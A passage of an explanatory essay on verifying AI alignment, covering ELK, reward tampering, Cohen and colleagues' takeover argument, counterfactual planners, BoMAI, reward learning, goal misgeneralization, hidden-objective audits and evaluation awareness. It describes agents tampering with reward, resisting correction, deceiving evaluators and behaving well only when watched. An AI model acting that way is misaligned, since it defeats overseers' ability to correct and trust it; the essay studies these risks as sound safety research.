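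| Reliance on the finished video prediction | The predictor represents the theft before it works out the whole video | It may be clear early on that people will never notice the theft |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits the concepts of one predictor only | A simulator could check for the expected predictor and give nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | A simulator may report tampering only in the case where people could see it | A reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent |
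| Answers that vary too little | Real situations differ even when the videos look the same | A reporter could vary its answers at random among stories that fit the video |

These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, but not how often. ARC rejected any method with a single plausible failure because it wanted one that would keep working however capable AI became. Christiano and colleagues thought the penalties on computation time and inconsistency had some promise. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. When ARC announced the competition in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it still described the problem as unsolved in the worst case.

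### Progress since 2021

Researchers have since built benchmarks for ELK and developed methods that try to read a language model's beliefs from its internals. Others have proposed systems that would be honest by design. Friedl and colleagues studied theoretically what training on human feedback could guarantee. They represented the problem with causal diagrams, in which arrows show how facts influence each other and what each party can observe.

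Let $y$ be a possible answer to a question, such as "real" or "fake". An honest agent gives the answer that it considers most probable:

$$y_{\text{honest}}=\arg\max_y P_A(y\mid o_A)$$

where $P_A$ stands for the agent's beliefs and $o_A$ for what it observes. Training, however, rewards the answer that the evaluator considers most probable, given the evaluator's own observations $o_E$:

$$y_{\text{simulated}}=\arg\max_y P(y\mid o_E)$$

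An agent that always gives this second answer is an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator. For example, an agent that has seen the swap may give the diamond a 1% chance of being real, while an evaluator who sees only the video would give it a 99% chance. The agent's honest answer is then "fake", but an evaluation simulator answers "real".

Friedl and colleagues first prove an encouraging result. In suitable environments, an agent that is capable enough and has enough information will have correct best guesses, so honest answers and true answers are the same. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a way to train honesty. Their main theorem shows where this breaks down. It assumes that:

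- the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations;
- the reward depends on whether the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess;
- the training method has no preference among agents that perform perfectly in training.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator.

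The main theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome, so a training method could usually produce honest agents without contradicting it. The result is still a serious obstacle to verification, because an agent can answer perfectly in training whether or not it is honest. The way round it is to use information other than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability (the study of a network's internals), and the penalties ARC explored also depend on internals.

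The proof assumes that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, so it does not address the ontology mismatch that worried ARC. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without shared concepts it may be hard even to define an honest answer, and they offer no solution to ELK.

### A reward for good results or for good readings

In the SmartVault, people decide what the score measures. Many agents instead learn from experience what brings reward, as PlaNet's reward model does. Shortly after MuZero's successor EfficientZero appeared, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether a vastly larger version would eventually learn enough to realise that it could get a lot of reward by hacking the channel that delivers it, and whether it would choose that plan.

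Kokotajlo also raised the opposite possibility, that the reward predictor might keep predicting a low reward for hacking because it had learned to recognise things that accompanied reward in training rather than to predict the reward itself. He guessed that the answer might be underdetermined, but that a predictor that generalised well ought to predict the high reward from hacking. He said he was asking because he was probably wrong.

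In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) turned this worry into an argument about evidence. They imagine a box that displays a number for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses equally well: its reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

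| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Reward received |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal operation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper in front of the lens | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The test counts against the hypothesis that the designers wanted the agent to learn. Any other test would have the same result, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the conclusion that the reward signal itself is the goal. The designers could punish the agent for using the piece of paper, but the punishment would also arrive as a reward signal, and the agent could conclude that it should stop them from sending such signals.

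The argument depends on six assumptions about an advanced agent, which in plain terms are:

1. It thinks of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands what it could gain by testing them, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the reading.
4. The test is cheap.
5. With enough possible actions, there is probably some way for it to take control of its reward.
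6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

An agent that had secured its reward would still gain from making interference less likely, and it could use almost unlimited resources to do so. Cohen and his colleagues conclude in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

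### Objections to the argument

The third assumption is the easiest to doubt. Both hypotheses fit the past data, so the agent has to rely on its built-in preferences to choose between them until it runs a test. Designers might be able to build an agent that strongly favours hypotheses about the world over hypotheses about its own sensors. Cohen and colleagues' argument would not apply to such an agent, but nobody has shown how to confirm that a trained network has this preference.

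Other critics doubt that an agent would want its reward at all. One gave the example of a monk who realises that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but declines them because they would replace his current goals. On this view, which Turner also defends, rewards in training shape what an agent comes to care about without becoming its goal. The critic who gave the monk example also did not see how a catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone, and pointed out that an agent might seize control of its reward for a different reason, to stop anyone from changing its values.

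Cohen replied that the agent's deeper reasons do not matter. If a game-playing agent uses the reward it observes to refine its idea of success, and then pursues success, it is deliberately optimising reward, whether out of competitiveness or for some other reason. As a comparison, he said that anyone could predict Edward Snowden would be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, even without knowing why he went.

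Cohen's reply is convincing for a planner that scores each future by the reward it expects to receive, the kind of agent discussed here. It is weaker for an agent that acts on learned desires, like the child in Byrnes's example who wants sweets rather than the brain signals they cause. The monk is safe from this temptation, but he learned his goals over a lifetime, and nobody can find them by reading his reward function.

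### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with how it is measured or computed. It differs from exploiting a gap in the rules, where the agent leaves the scoring process alone. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) proposes current-RF optimization, a design principle that protects against an agent rewriting its reward function (RF).

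An agent could value a plan by the rewards it will actually be given, using whichever reward function $R_k$ is installed at step $k$. Everitt and colleagues' agent uses today's function, $R_0$, for every future step:

$$S_{\text{received}}=\sum_{k}\gamma^k R_k(s_k)\qquad\qquad S_{\text{current}}=\sum_{k}\gamma^k R_0(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the predicted state at step $k$. Suppose a factory robot gets 1 point for each gearbox and can assemble 8 a day. It could instead spend today rewriting its reward function to pay 1,000 points for every idle day. Over ten days, ignoring the discount, assembly earns 80 points. Tampering earns 9,000 by the functions that will be installed, but 0 by today's function, since it produces no gearboxes. An agent that plans with $S_{\text{current}}$ goes on assembling.

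A planner already works this way if it computes its score from fixed code, as with LeCun's intrinsic cost module. PlaNet and EfficientZero do not, because they learn to predict the reward they receive, and an accurate prediction would include the 9,000 points.

The principle does not protect the diamond. If today's function scores camera footage, it also gives full marks to a photograph of the diamond taped in front of the camera. The robot may also have a reason to resist correction. If its owners plan to switch it to making pumps tomorrow, today's function scores the next ten days at 8 points with the switch and 80 without it, so the robot gets a higher score by preventing the switch. Designers can remove this incentive by having the planner assume that it will keep acting on today's function whatever the owners do, so that the planned switch doesn't affect any plan's score.

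### Holtman's counterfactual planner

This remedy makes the planner reason about a future its designers know to be false. Holtman (2021) builds a general method on the same idea in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. The agent learns a model of the real world, and its designers specify a change to the model. The agent then finds the best action in the altered world and takes it in the real one.

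Holtman introduces altered worlds with a game in which a player adds the numbers on a green die and a red die. He constructs a different world by putting a 6 on every side of the red die and leaving everything else unchanged. The new model is deliberately false but exact, and anyone can calculate what happens in it.

For one of his agents, the change concerns a terminal where people can enter an improved reward function while the agent is running. In the real world, a new entry changes the reward the agent will work for later, but later entries have no such effect in the planning world.

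To see the difference this makes, suppose that the present function gives 1 point per paperclip and that honest work would produce a million. Suppose also that a rewritten function would pay $10^{10{,}000}$ points. An agent that planned with the real consequences would try to get the new function entered, even if the chance of success were only one in $10^{9{,}000}$, because the attempt would still be worth

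$$10^{10{,}000}\times 10^{-9{,}000}=10^{1{,}000}$$

points on average. In the planning world the attempt is worth nothing, and it uses up time that could go into making paperclips. When people do enter a better function, the agent adopts it and plans with that one from then on.

The method belongs to a family described in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). These methods make an agent indifferent to some event by changing its reward in a fairly simple way, even if the reward is too complex for people to understand. The indifference should also persist if the agent becomes far more capable than the people who control it. Holtman also applies his version to an emergency stop button and to an interlock that stops the agent before an intelligence explosion (runaway growth in its abilities).

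An agent that follows the specification provably gains no direct payoff from manipulating the terminal, but it also has no reason to protect it. If the terminal contained enough steel for 50 paperclips, the planner would have a reason to take it apart, and its owners would have to give the terminal a value of its own or put it out of reach. They would also have to locate the terminal's influence in the learned model before they could remove that influence. This is easy in a diagram with labelled parts but hard in a network whose latent states nobody can read. Holtman treats protecting the computer that runs the agent as a further problem.

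The design also relies on people to notice that the current reward is wrong. If the reward function gives a high score for footage of a diamond, the agent will fake the footage until someone enters a better function, and the fake footage may stop people from realising that the function needs replacing.

### A boxed agent and a benign world model

An earlier paper by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes an agent that may care about its reward signal but gains nothing by seeking power to control it. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, and the agent considers only rewards from the current episode when it chooses actions. By the time its actions can affect the outside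 world, it has already received every reward it cares about, so taking over a power station, for example, would not help it.

This reasoning holds only if the agent understands its situation correctly. BoMAI considers a huge set of world models and, at the start of each episode, adopts one that is most probable given its experience. Suppose that in one model the reward is whatever the operator types in the room, while in another it depends on events outside, such as what the operator's employer thinks of the work. If the two models have always predicted the same rewards, the agent cannot tell from experience which is correct, and an agent that adopted the second would have a reason to influence the employer.

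Cohen and colleagues therefore define a world model as benign if, roughly, the rewards it predicts within an episode do not depend on how the agent's actions affect the world outside the room. An agent that plans with such a model has no incentive to change anything there.

To favour benign models, they penalise memory. Leaving out other factors, a model $\nu$ (nu) that needs $\ell(\nu)$ units of memory starts with a weight of

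$$w(\nu)\propto \beta^{\,\ell(\nu)},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

If the model of the room needs 1,000 units and the model that includes the employer needs 1,010, then with $\beta=\tfrac12$ the room model starts out $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as probable. With $\beta=\tfrac1{10}$, it starts out ten billion times as probable. This ratio stays the same as long as the two models predict the agent's experience equally well.

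Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's model will eventually be benign, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty gets harsher. The proof assumes that any non-benign model that predicts the agent's experience accurately enough uses more memory than the true model of the room. This is plausible, since simulating a room and a city should take more memory than simulating the room alone. They report some empirical support for the assumption but have not proved it.

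Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes. The agent asks for the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and these requests become rare over time. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. To guarantee that, the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, and they say no computer could come close to running such an agent. They hope practical systems can borrow the design.

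The theorem guarantees that the model is eventually benign but not by when, which matters for verification because an agent in its early episodes could still be planning with a model that isn't. The physical premise must also hold, because a room that leaks radio signals would let the agent affect the outside world before the episode ends.

A benign world model in this sense also does not make the agent's objective benign. BoMAI has no incentive to seize power outside the room, but it does have one to get high rewards from the operator inside by any means available, including persuasion and deceit. If it recommended a plan for guarding the diamond, the operator would have to decide the plan's reward before opening the door, without being able to check what had happened to the diamond.

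## Can a test confirm that the agent's values match its stated reward?

A well-chosen reward is reassuring only if the agent acts on it. Engineers could check by comparing the agent's behaviour with the actions that score well under the reward. A robot that carries a glass around the dinner plates in a hundred kitchens seems to care about the plates, but its behaviour also fits many other rewards, including some that nobody would approve. To rule those out, the engineers need either evidence beyond the agent's behaviour or an assumption about how it turns rewards into actions.

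### Three explanations of the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved how little we can infer about an agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. They asked how a machine could infer a person's values, but their argument applies to any agent. They use "planner" for any rule that turns a reward into a policy, whether or not it searches.

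Suppose a robot brings water whenever someone asks for it. At least three combinations of planner and reward explain this:

| Planner | Reward for bringing water | Reward for anything else | What the robot does |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Brings water |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Brings water |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Brings water |

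The same construction works for any policy $\pi$. Let $R_\pi$ pay 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes in each state and 0 for every other action. Write $g$ for the planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, $-g$ for the one that takes the lowest, and $h_\pi$ for the one that follows $\pi$ whatever the reward. Then

$$g(R_\pi) = (-g)(-R_\pi) = h_\pi(0) = \pi$$

The planner $g$ looks only one step ahead, but that is enough to maximize this reward, which gives the full point at every step. The planner $-g$ always gets the worst result its reward allows. Every reward fits every policy with some planner. For example, a reward for smashing glasses fits the helpful robot if its planner responds to any reward by bringing water.

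Watching for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state. They also show that if a machine acts on its guess about a person's reward but knows nothing about the person's planner, then whatever it does, some reward that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation of a policy has to contain enough information to generate it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. Each explanation in the table adds only a line or two to that description, so all three are among the simplest available. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes about a line,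 so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's real reward from its exact opposite.

The real explanation of a person's behavior is probably much longer, because it has to include how the person falls short of their goals. In one experiment the researchers cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the real explanation is longer is a conjecture, and the proofs also assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Even so, anyone who expects simplicity to identify the real explanation now has to show why it would.

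Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about the planner. The Utiliscope in *Finding Goals in the World Model* favours utility functions that make the operator look competent. A reward of zero gains nothing from this preference, because every policy does equally well under it, and a reversed reward makes the operator look very incompetent. But the designers chose the preference for competence, and no observation of the operator could have supplied it.

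### What the planner's code settles

Engineers can read a robot's planner, which nobody can do with a person's. If the robot's code searches for the highest score, they can rule out the perverse planner and the one that ignores its reward. This is an advantage of planning agents, but it applies only to the parts that are code. In MuZero, a trained policy network determines which futures the search tries, and nobody can tell from the code whether that network works for or against the reward.

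Even if we know that the agent maximises a reward, that reward could be any for which its actions are the best ones. If people wrote the reward by hand, they can read it. If training produced it, they need to know which rewards their data could have ruled out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked this out for the usual kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assuming unlimited data and a world with finitely many states.

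One kind of ambiguity arises when an action's result is uncertain. Suppose a drawer opens on half of all pulls. One reward gives 10 points if it opens and none if it sticks, and another gives the reverse. A pull earns 5 points on average under either, so even someone who knew the exact value of every action could not tell the two rewards apart.

Another kind is potential shaping, which adds points for arriving somewhere and takes them away again for leaving:

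$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\Phi$ (phi) can assign any number to each state. Over a plan of $H$ steps, almost all of the additions cancel:

$$S' = S + \gamma^{H}\Phi(z_H) - \Phi(z_0)$$

All plans start from the same state, so the last term does not affect their order. In an endless plan, the middle term shrinks to zero, and the two rewards lead to the same actions. With a short horizon, the middle term can still affect the choice. For example, with two steps, a discount of 0.9 and a $\Phi$ of 10 at the window seat, any plan that ends there gains 8.1 points. Unless the planner also has a value function that cancels this bonus, two rewards that produce the same behaviour in an ideal agent can lead a real planner to choose different seats.

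Skalse and colleagues obtained these results, among others:

| What people observe | What the evidence cannot settle |
|---|---|
| The value of every action in every state | How the reward is divided among an action's possible results |
| The policy of an agent that errs more often when actions are close in value | The same, and potential shaping |
| Every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
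| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length | Rewards for events that cannot happen |
| Comparisons without any mistakes | The same, the scale of the reward, and sometimes more |

People's choices reveal more about their preferences if they sometimes make mistakes. In the usual model of noisy choice, someone picks the better of two clips 73% of the time if it is better by 1 point and 95% of the time if it is better by 3, so the rate of mistakes shows how strong the preference is. The choices of someone who never errs show only the order of their preferences. For example, they might show that the person prefers a prompt glass of water to a late one and a late one to a spilled one, but not whether a robot should risk a 10% chance of spilling to be prompt. This result depends on people making mistakes in just the way the model describes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge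 that people rarely do.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays in the environment where it learned its reward, because most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy there. It becomes serious when the environment changes. If engineers oil the drawer so that it always opens, one of the two rewards now gives 10 points for a pull and the other gives none. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, a reward that fits the old data perfectly may give that action any average score. The theorem covers all data that can be computed from the values of actions, including behaviour, but it applies only when the reward can depend on an action's outcome. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, this particular problem disappears.

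### A driving test for values

Testers may not need to identify the reward, since two different rewards can recommend the same conduct. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the shortest exam that would separate robots whose conduct a person would endorse from all others, and compared it to a driver's test. They call a robot's policy $\pi'$ $\epsilon$-value aligned with a person whose reward is $R$ if

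$$V^{*}_{R}(s) - V^{\pi'}_{R}(s) \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every state } s$$

Wherever the robot starts, its policy earns a total within $\epsilon$ points of the best possible, as scored by the person's reward. Exact alignment means $\epsilon$ is zero.

The exact tests assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are best under some reward. They also assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ gives the features of state $s$ and $w$ gives the weight of each feature.

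Take the robot at the crowded dinner table, which can push a plate onto the floor and finish in 3 seconds or go round and finish in 10. The person's reward takes away 1 point per second and 50 per plate. If the robot's weights are $w_t$ for a second and $w_p$ for a plate, going round beats pushing whenever

$$7w_t - w_p > 0$$

- A robot with weights of −1 and −5 gets −7 + 5 = −2 and fails.
- A robot with weights of −2 and −20 gets −14 + 20 = 6 and passes, although its weights differ from the person's.
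- A robot whose weights are both zero gets 0 and fails, as it should, because it has no reason to go round.
- A robot with the person's weights reversed gets 7 − 50 = −43 and fails.

So the assumption of rationality lets a test exclude the reversed reward and the empty one, which simplicity could not. A full exam has one such inequality for each choice between a best action and a worse one, after the testers drop those that the others already imply. How many questions it takes depends on what the tester may see. For a reward with $k$ features, Brown and colleagues give these figures:

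| What the tester may ask about | Questions needed for an exact test |
|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most $k$ |
| Its values for states and actions | At most $k(d+1)$, where $d$ is the most states that can follow one action |
| Its preferences between trajectories | A number that grows only logarithmically |
| Its actions | No exact test exists |

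In one example, a robot has to cross an island to a goal without falling into the water. Two questions are enough to determine whether its values match the stated reward: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

Asking a robot which action it would take is not enough to confirm its values, because a robot that answers correctly for some state might act differently the next time it is there. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which states to ask about. The best was nearly perfect in small grid worlds, but a misaligned robot could still pass.

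Researchers also tested the case closest to ordinary life, in which neither the person nor the robot can write down a reward and each can only indicate which of two trajectories it prefers. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best exams classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the exam was right 72% of the time, which is encouraging for a first attempt but not accurate enough for approving a robot to drive.

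An exam also covers only the environment it was written for. The robot with weights of −2 and −20 passed at the first table. At a larger table, suppose going round takes 20 seconds longer than pushing the plate. The person would still go round, since they would lose 20 points for the delay but 50 for the plate. The robot would push the plate, because it would lose 40 points for the delay but only 20 for the plate.

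Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify a rational robot in every environment with the same states and reward. However, the tester must know the person's reward exactly, be able to build whatever environments the proof requires, and obtain the robot's entire policy in each one. For a robot with millions of possible states, obtaining the policy for even one environment could take too long to be practical.

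The researchers say their biggest assumption is that both rewards use the same features. If the list of features leaves out the plate, neither reward can depend on it, and a robot that sweeps dinners onto the floor still passes the test. A test of this kind can therefore confirm only that the robot weighs the listed features as people do.

### Letting people judge imagined futures

A person who cannot write down a reward may still recognise a bad outcome when they see one. A world model can show such outcomes without anyone having to suffer them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST on this idea:

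1. An agent explores, in these experiments by acting at random, and the recordings train a world model.
2. An optimiser uses the model to make up trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the average of their predictions, with fixed points for each label, becomes the reward.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the user is satisfied.
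5. A planner uses the world model and the learned reward to act.

The method asks about four kinds of trajectory: those on which the networks disagree most, those they score highest, those they score lowest, and those least like anything the user has labelled. To produce each query $\tau$ (tau), the optimiser maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures one of these four qualities, $p$ is how likely the world model considers the trajectory, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be.

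Byrnes argues that a search will find the errors in whatever judges it. Here, people use a search for the highest-scoring trajectories to find those errors deliberately and correct them before the robot can act on them. Imagined events can also fill the gap that Skalse and colleagues found in comparisons, since people can judge events that could not happen during training but might happen later.

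In the clearest experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. It started near the goal during training and near the trap during the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Two comparison methods used feedback only on trajectories the agent had actually followed. They did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Because moving up and to the right led to the goal, their reward models also gave higher rewards for going further in that direction, which led to the trap.

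Because the researchers designed this task so that ordinary exploration would rarely find the trap, the 75% shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it does. The users were programs that labelled every state correctly. The method worked best on a car-racing game when $\lambda$ forced the trajectories to be realistic, but on the map it needed unrealistic ones. Real users may find unrealistic footage hard to judge, which would limit how far the search for errors can go. A planner that searches harder in use than the optimiser did in training could still find an error that no user saw.

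In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) later used ReQueST to train an agent to collect objects in a three-dimensional world, with human contractors providing all the data. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that ReQueST keeps the user waiting while it computes each new batch of queries. In their method, DROPJ, the user plays a racing game inside the learned world model for a few minutes and leaves the road on purpose. The user then compares pairs of clips from that session and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. An ordinary preference might get a label of 0.75, and one based on safety might get a label of 1.

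The difference matters because the reward model can fit a label of 0.75 exactly, by scoring the preferred clip $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ points above the other. It can never quite fit a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. In tests with real users, these safety reasons could make the driving significantly safer, though sometimes slower or less safe in another way. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that such reward models put safety first, but the proof shows only that training pushes harder on the safety labels, and it sets no limit on how often the car will crash.

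The recordings need to include accidents so that the world model can learn about them. The researchers suggest staging these cheaply, for example by letting a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does without recordings. Its imagined trajectories are lists of feature values drawn at random, many of them physically impossible, which a person or a language model compares. The comparisons produce a set of weights on named features, the form of reward that Brown's exams require.

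All of these methods share the SmartVault's weakness, since users cannot mark down harm that a clip does not show.

### What agents learned from a coin

A planner applies the reward it has, even if that reward is wrong, whereas a policy trained on a reward may have learned something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with policies trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In every training level, the coin was against the wall at the right-hand end.

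The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a different goal. The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in every training level, so training did not favour one goal over the other.

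The same pattern appeared in other games. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent, rewarded for opening chests, was trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected far more than it could use.

Like many such agents, the CoinRun agent had a critic, which guided the training of its policy. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. It gave high values to the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed it should have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. This one agent therefore had three different objectives, because its reward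 was for getting the coin, its critic gave high values to reaching the wall, and its policy was to go right.

A planner with a hand-written reward is much less exposed to this, but only over the steps it scores with that rule. The rule would give 10 points to any plan that the world model predicted would reach a coin, wherever the coin was. If the coin lies beyond the planner's horizon, however, the choice of plan depends on the value function, and one like the critic in CoinRun would send the planner to the wall. A planner using a reward model learned from the same levels could make this mistake even with the coin right in front of it.

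Once the researchers knew about the problem, they greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward and pursued the coin correctly. But a test can reveal the problem only if someone thinks to move the coin. This agent would have passed ten thousand tests on ordinary levels, and a household robot may have learned shortcuts that are much harder to guess than "go right".

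### Searching for a hidden objective

When testers don't know what to look for, their success can depend on what they can examine. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a language model trained to give answers that reward models wrongly rate highly, and not to admit this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

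With so few teams and a single model, this is a demonstration rather than a measurement. People had also planted the objective, partly by training the model on documents about the flaws of reward models, and teams could search those documents for clues. An objective that arose by accident, like running to the right, might leave no such clues. Still, the result fits Brown and colleagues' proof, for much simpler robots, that testers who see only behaviour are at a great disadvantage.

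### Agents that recognise a test

The CoinRun agent did not hide its goal, and a single level with the coin moved would have exposed it. Tests become much weaker if an agent can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently then, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) examines what alignment tests can measure. They can reveal violations and show how robust an agent's behaviour is within a fixed set of test conditions. But if the agent's policy responds to signs of a test, the same results can fit several hypotheses about what the agent is really like.

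Suppose testers think there is a 90% chance that a robot is benign and a 10% chance that it behaves well only during tests. If the second kind of robot always recognises a test, both kinds pass every time, so after a thousand passes the testers should still put the chance of the second kind at 10%.

Now suppose the bad robot fails to recognise one test in a hundred, and misbehaves whenever that happens. It would get through 300 tests with a probability of $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. If the robot has passed them all, the chance that it is bad falls to

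$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05} \approx 0.6\%$$

Making the tests slightly more realistic can therefore help more than adding any number of tests that the agent recognizes as tests. The calculation assumes that the robot's failures to recognize a test are independent of each other. If it fails to recognize a test only in a particular kind of kitchen, for example, 300 tests in other kitchens would still reveal nothing.

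A planning agent can behave this way without a separate wish to deceive. The robot whose reward leaves out the plate may have a world model that predicts engineers will switch it off if they see it push a dinner onto the floor. Pushing the plate in front of them would then lose it all the points it could have earned later, so it goes round the table while they watch and pushes the plate once they have left. An exam based on preferences fails in the same way if the robot's answers affect what happens to it, because the proofs assume that the answers reflect its reward.

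Because a planner has separate parts, testers can inspect them for evidence that its behaviour may not reveal. They can read a hand-written reward even if the robot knows they are reading it. If they can also decode its imagined futures, they can look for one in which the engineers reach for the switch, or remove the engineers from the robot's latent state and see whether the chosen plan changes. Both checks miss any planning inside a trained network. A robot that can predict how engineers will react to a broken plate might also predict how they will react to what they find in its plans.
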